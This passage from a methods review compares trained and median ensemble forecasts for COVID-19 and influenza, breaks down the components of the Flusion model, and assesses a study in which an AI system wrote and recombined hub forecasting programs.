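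The other reason was that the trained ensembles could overshoot peaks. They gave most of their weight to models that continued the recent trend, because those models are right in most weeks. In Oklahoma in January 2021, two models held about 80% of the weight for cases, and the trained ensemble overshot the peak. As described earlier, weights estimated during growth carry this risk.

The hub's later work confirmed that training the ensemble improved forecasts of deaths but not of cases, for which the best models kept changing (*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). The hub still published a trained ensemble for cases alongside the median from February 2021 (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*). The European Covid-19 hub replaced its equal-weight mean with a median in July 2021 (*Predictive performance of multi-model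 ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*).

#### Three seasons of influenza

The researchers from CDC and the University of Massachusetts who wrote the retrospective evaluation tested trained ensembles on three influenza seasons. They gave model $m$ the weight

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

where $r_m$ is its relative WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks. With $\theta = 0$, all the weights are equal. With $\theta = 2$, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 2.2 times the weight of one with 1.2. Each week, they chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over the training weeks, using only data available at the time, and allowed no model more than 30% of the weight. The table divides each trained ensemble's WIS by that of the plain median, so values below 1 mean that training helped.

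| Method and training weeks | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
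| Mean, 6 | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

At least one trained version beat the plain median in every column, but with six versions to choose from, this would often happen by chance. Doing well in one season did not reliably predict doing well in the next. The six-week mean was the best version for the states in 2023–24 and the worst in 2024–25. The best national version in 2023–24 also did worse than the plain median in 2024–25. Two versions tied for best national forecast in 2022–23, but the next season one was 9% better than the plain median and the other was 11% worse.

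The state results are more encouraging than the researchers' cautious conclusion suggests. Both versions with a two-week training window beat the plain median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. But for the national forecast in 2022–23, the two-week mean's WIS was more than twice the plain median's. An agency that cares more about avoiding a very bad forecast than about gaining a few per cent has good reason to keep the plain median, as the researchers suggest for now.

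These tests also had far more data for setting weights than most disease papers do. They pooled the scores of about 50 states and territories, whereas a hospital with one series would have to estimate its weights from a few recent errors.

### Was Flusion's success due to combining?

Flusion, the top influenza model of 2023–24, is itself an ensemble that averages the quantiles from three models with equal weights. Two use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by those before it. One of these two uses the change in admissions and other information such as the time of year, but not the recent level of admissions. The third is a linear autoregression on the last eight weeks, with an extra term for Christmas.

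After the season, Ray and colleagues scored the components separately, using the data that would have been available each week.

| | Relative WIS | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 0.625 | 0.682 |
| Boosting without the recent level | 0.698 | 0.775 |
| Autoregression | 0.815 | 0.884 |
| All three (Flusion) | 0.622 | 0.686 |
| Boosting and autoregression | 0.618 | 0.668 |

Flusion's WIS was 13% lower than the average of its components' scores but only 0.5% lower than its best component's. On MAE, the best component was slightly better than Flusion. The main boosting model would have ranked first that season by itself. Flusion did beat every other model, but the credit belongs to one component rather than to the combination.

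The autoregression performed worst of the three models, but adding it to the main boosting model lowered the WIS by about 1%, while adding the second boosting model raised it slightly. This is consistent with the theory of averaging, in which a weaker model can improve a combination more than a stronger one.

The amount of training data mattered much more. The main boosting model was trained on all locations together, using hospital admissions and two other kinds of influenza data with much longer histories. Its relative WIS rose from 0.625 to 0.780 when Ray and colleagues trained it separately for each location, and to 0.857 when they used all locations but only the admissions data. Either change would have made it worse than the hub ensemble.

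Pooling also helps simple models. Flusion's autoregression shares its coefficients across all locations, and on its own it would have ranked near the top of the teams' models. A similar model was among the best for Covid-19 admissions in 2024–25. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an autoregression on six past values, with shared coefficients, fitted to the fourth root of the data. This is simpler than many of the ARIMA models in disease papers, but each coefficient is estimated from about 50 series instead of one. A forecast for one hospital might therefore improve more from adding other hospitals' data than from adding a neural network.

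### Hub models recombined by an AI system

Aygün and colleagues, who worked mostly at Google, used an AI system to create combinations of hub models. The system prompts a large language model to write a forecasting program, runs and scores the program, and then prompts for improvements to the more promising versions. The researchers first used it to rebuild eight models from the Covid-19 hub, based on the teams' short public descriptions. They then used a language model to compare each pair of rebuilt models, and instructed the system to write a program combining the best parts of both. The new program can mix the two methods at any stage, so it doesn't necessarily average their forecasts.

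Eight models make 28 pairs, and the system produced a recombination for each. The study reports results for 26 of them, and 11 (42%) had a lower WIS than both parents. That is not many more than the nine or so expected by chance, since a recombination would come first a third of the time if it and its two parents were equally good. Even if the 26 comparisons were independent, chance would produce 11 or more such wins about 22% of the time, and they are not independent because each parent appears in several pairs.

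Aygün and colleagues also compared the programs with the hub ensemble. Fourteen had a lower WIS than the ensemble: ten of the 26 recombinations, one of the eight rebuilt hub models, and three programs that followed ideas from other AI research tools. The higher success rate among recombinations is better evidence that recombining helped, but each recombination also benefited from a new round of automated search, which could have improved a single model too.

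The test used forecasts made on three dates in April 2025, each for the current week and the next three. With 52 states and territories, that makes 624 forecasts, but they cover at most six different weeks of one season. A method that suited the national trend that month would have done well in many states at once. The researchers did keep these weeks separate from the six earlier weeks on which the system scored and improved its programs.

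A retrospective test can show that a program would have forecast well from the data it received, but this one cannot show that the program would have beaten the hub in real time. The researchers used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub's teams had to work with the counts first reported each week, before any corrections. Six of the eight rebuilt models scored better than the original submissions, even though they followed the same basic methods. Automated tuning could explain this, but cleaner data may also have helped, and the recombinations would have had the same advantage.

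A longer test in the same study covered the 2024–25 season. At regular intervals, the system chose a program by its performance over the previous six weeks and used it for the following weeks. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub ensemble. The longer period makes this 10% lead less likely to be luck, but the test used the same corrected data. To settle the question, the researchers would have to submit the programs' forecasts to the hub before the outcomes are known, as the other teams do.
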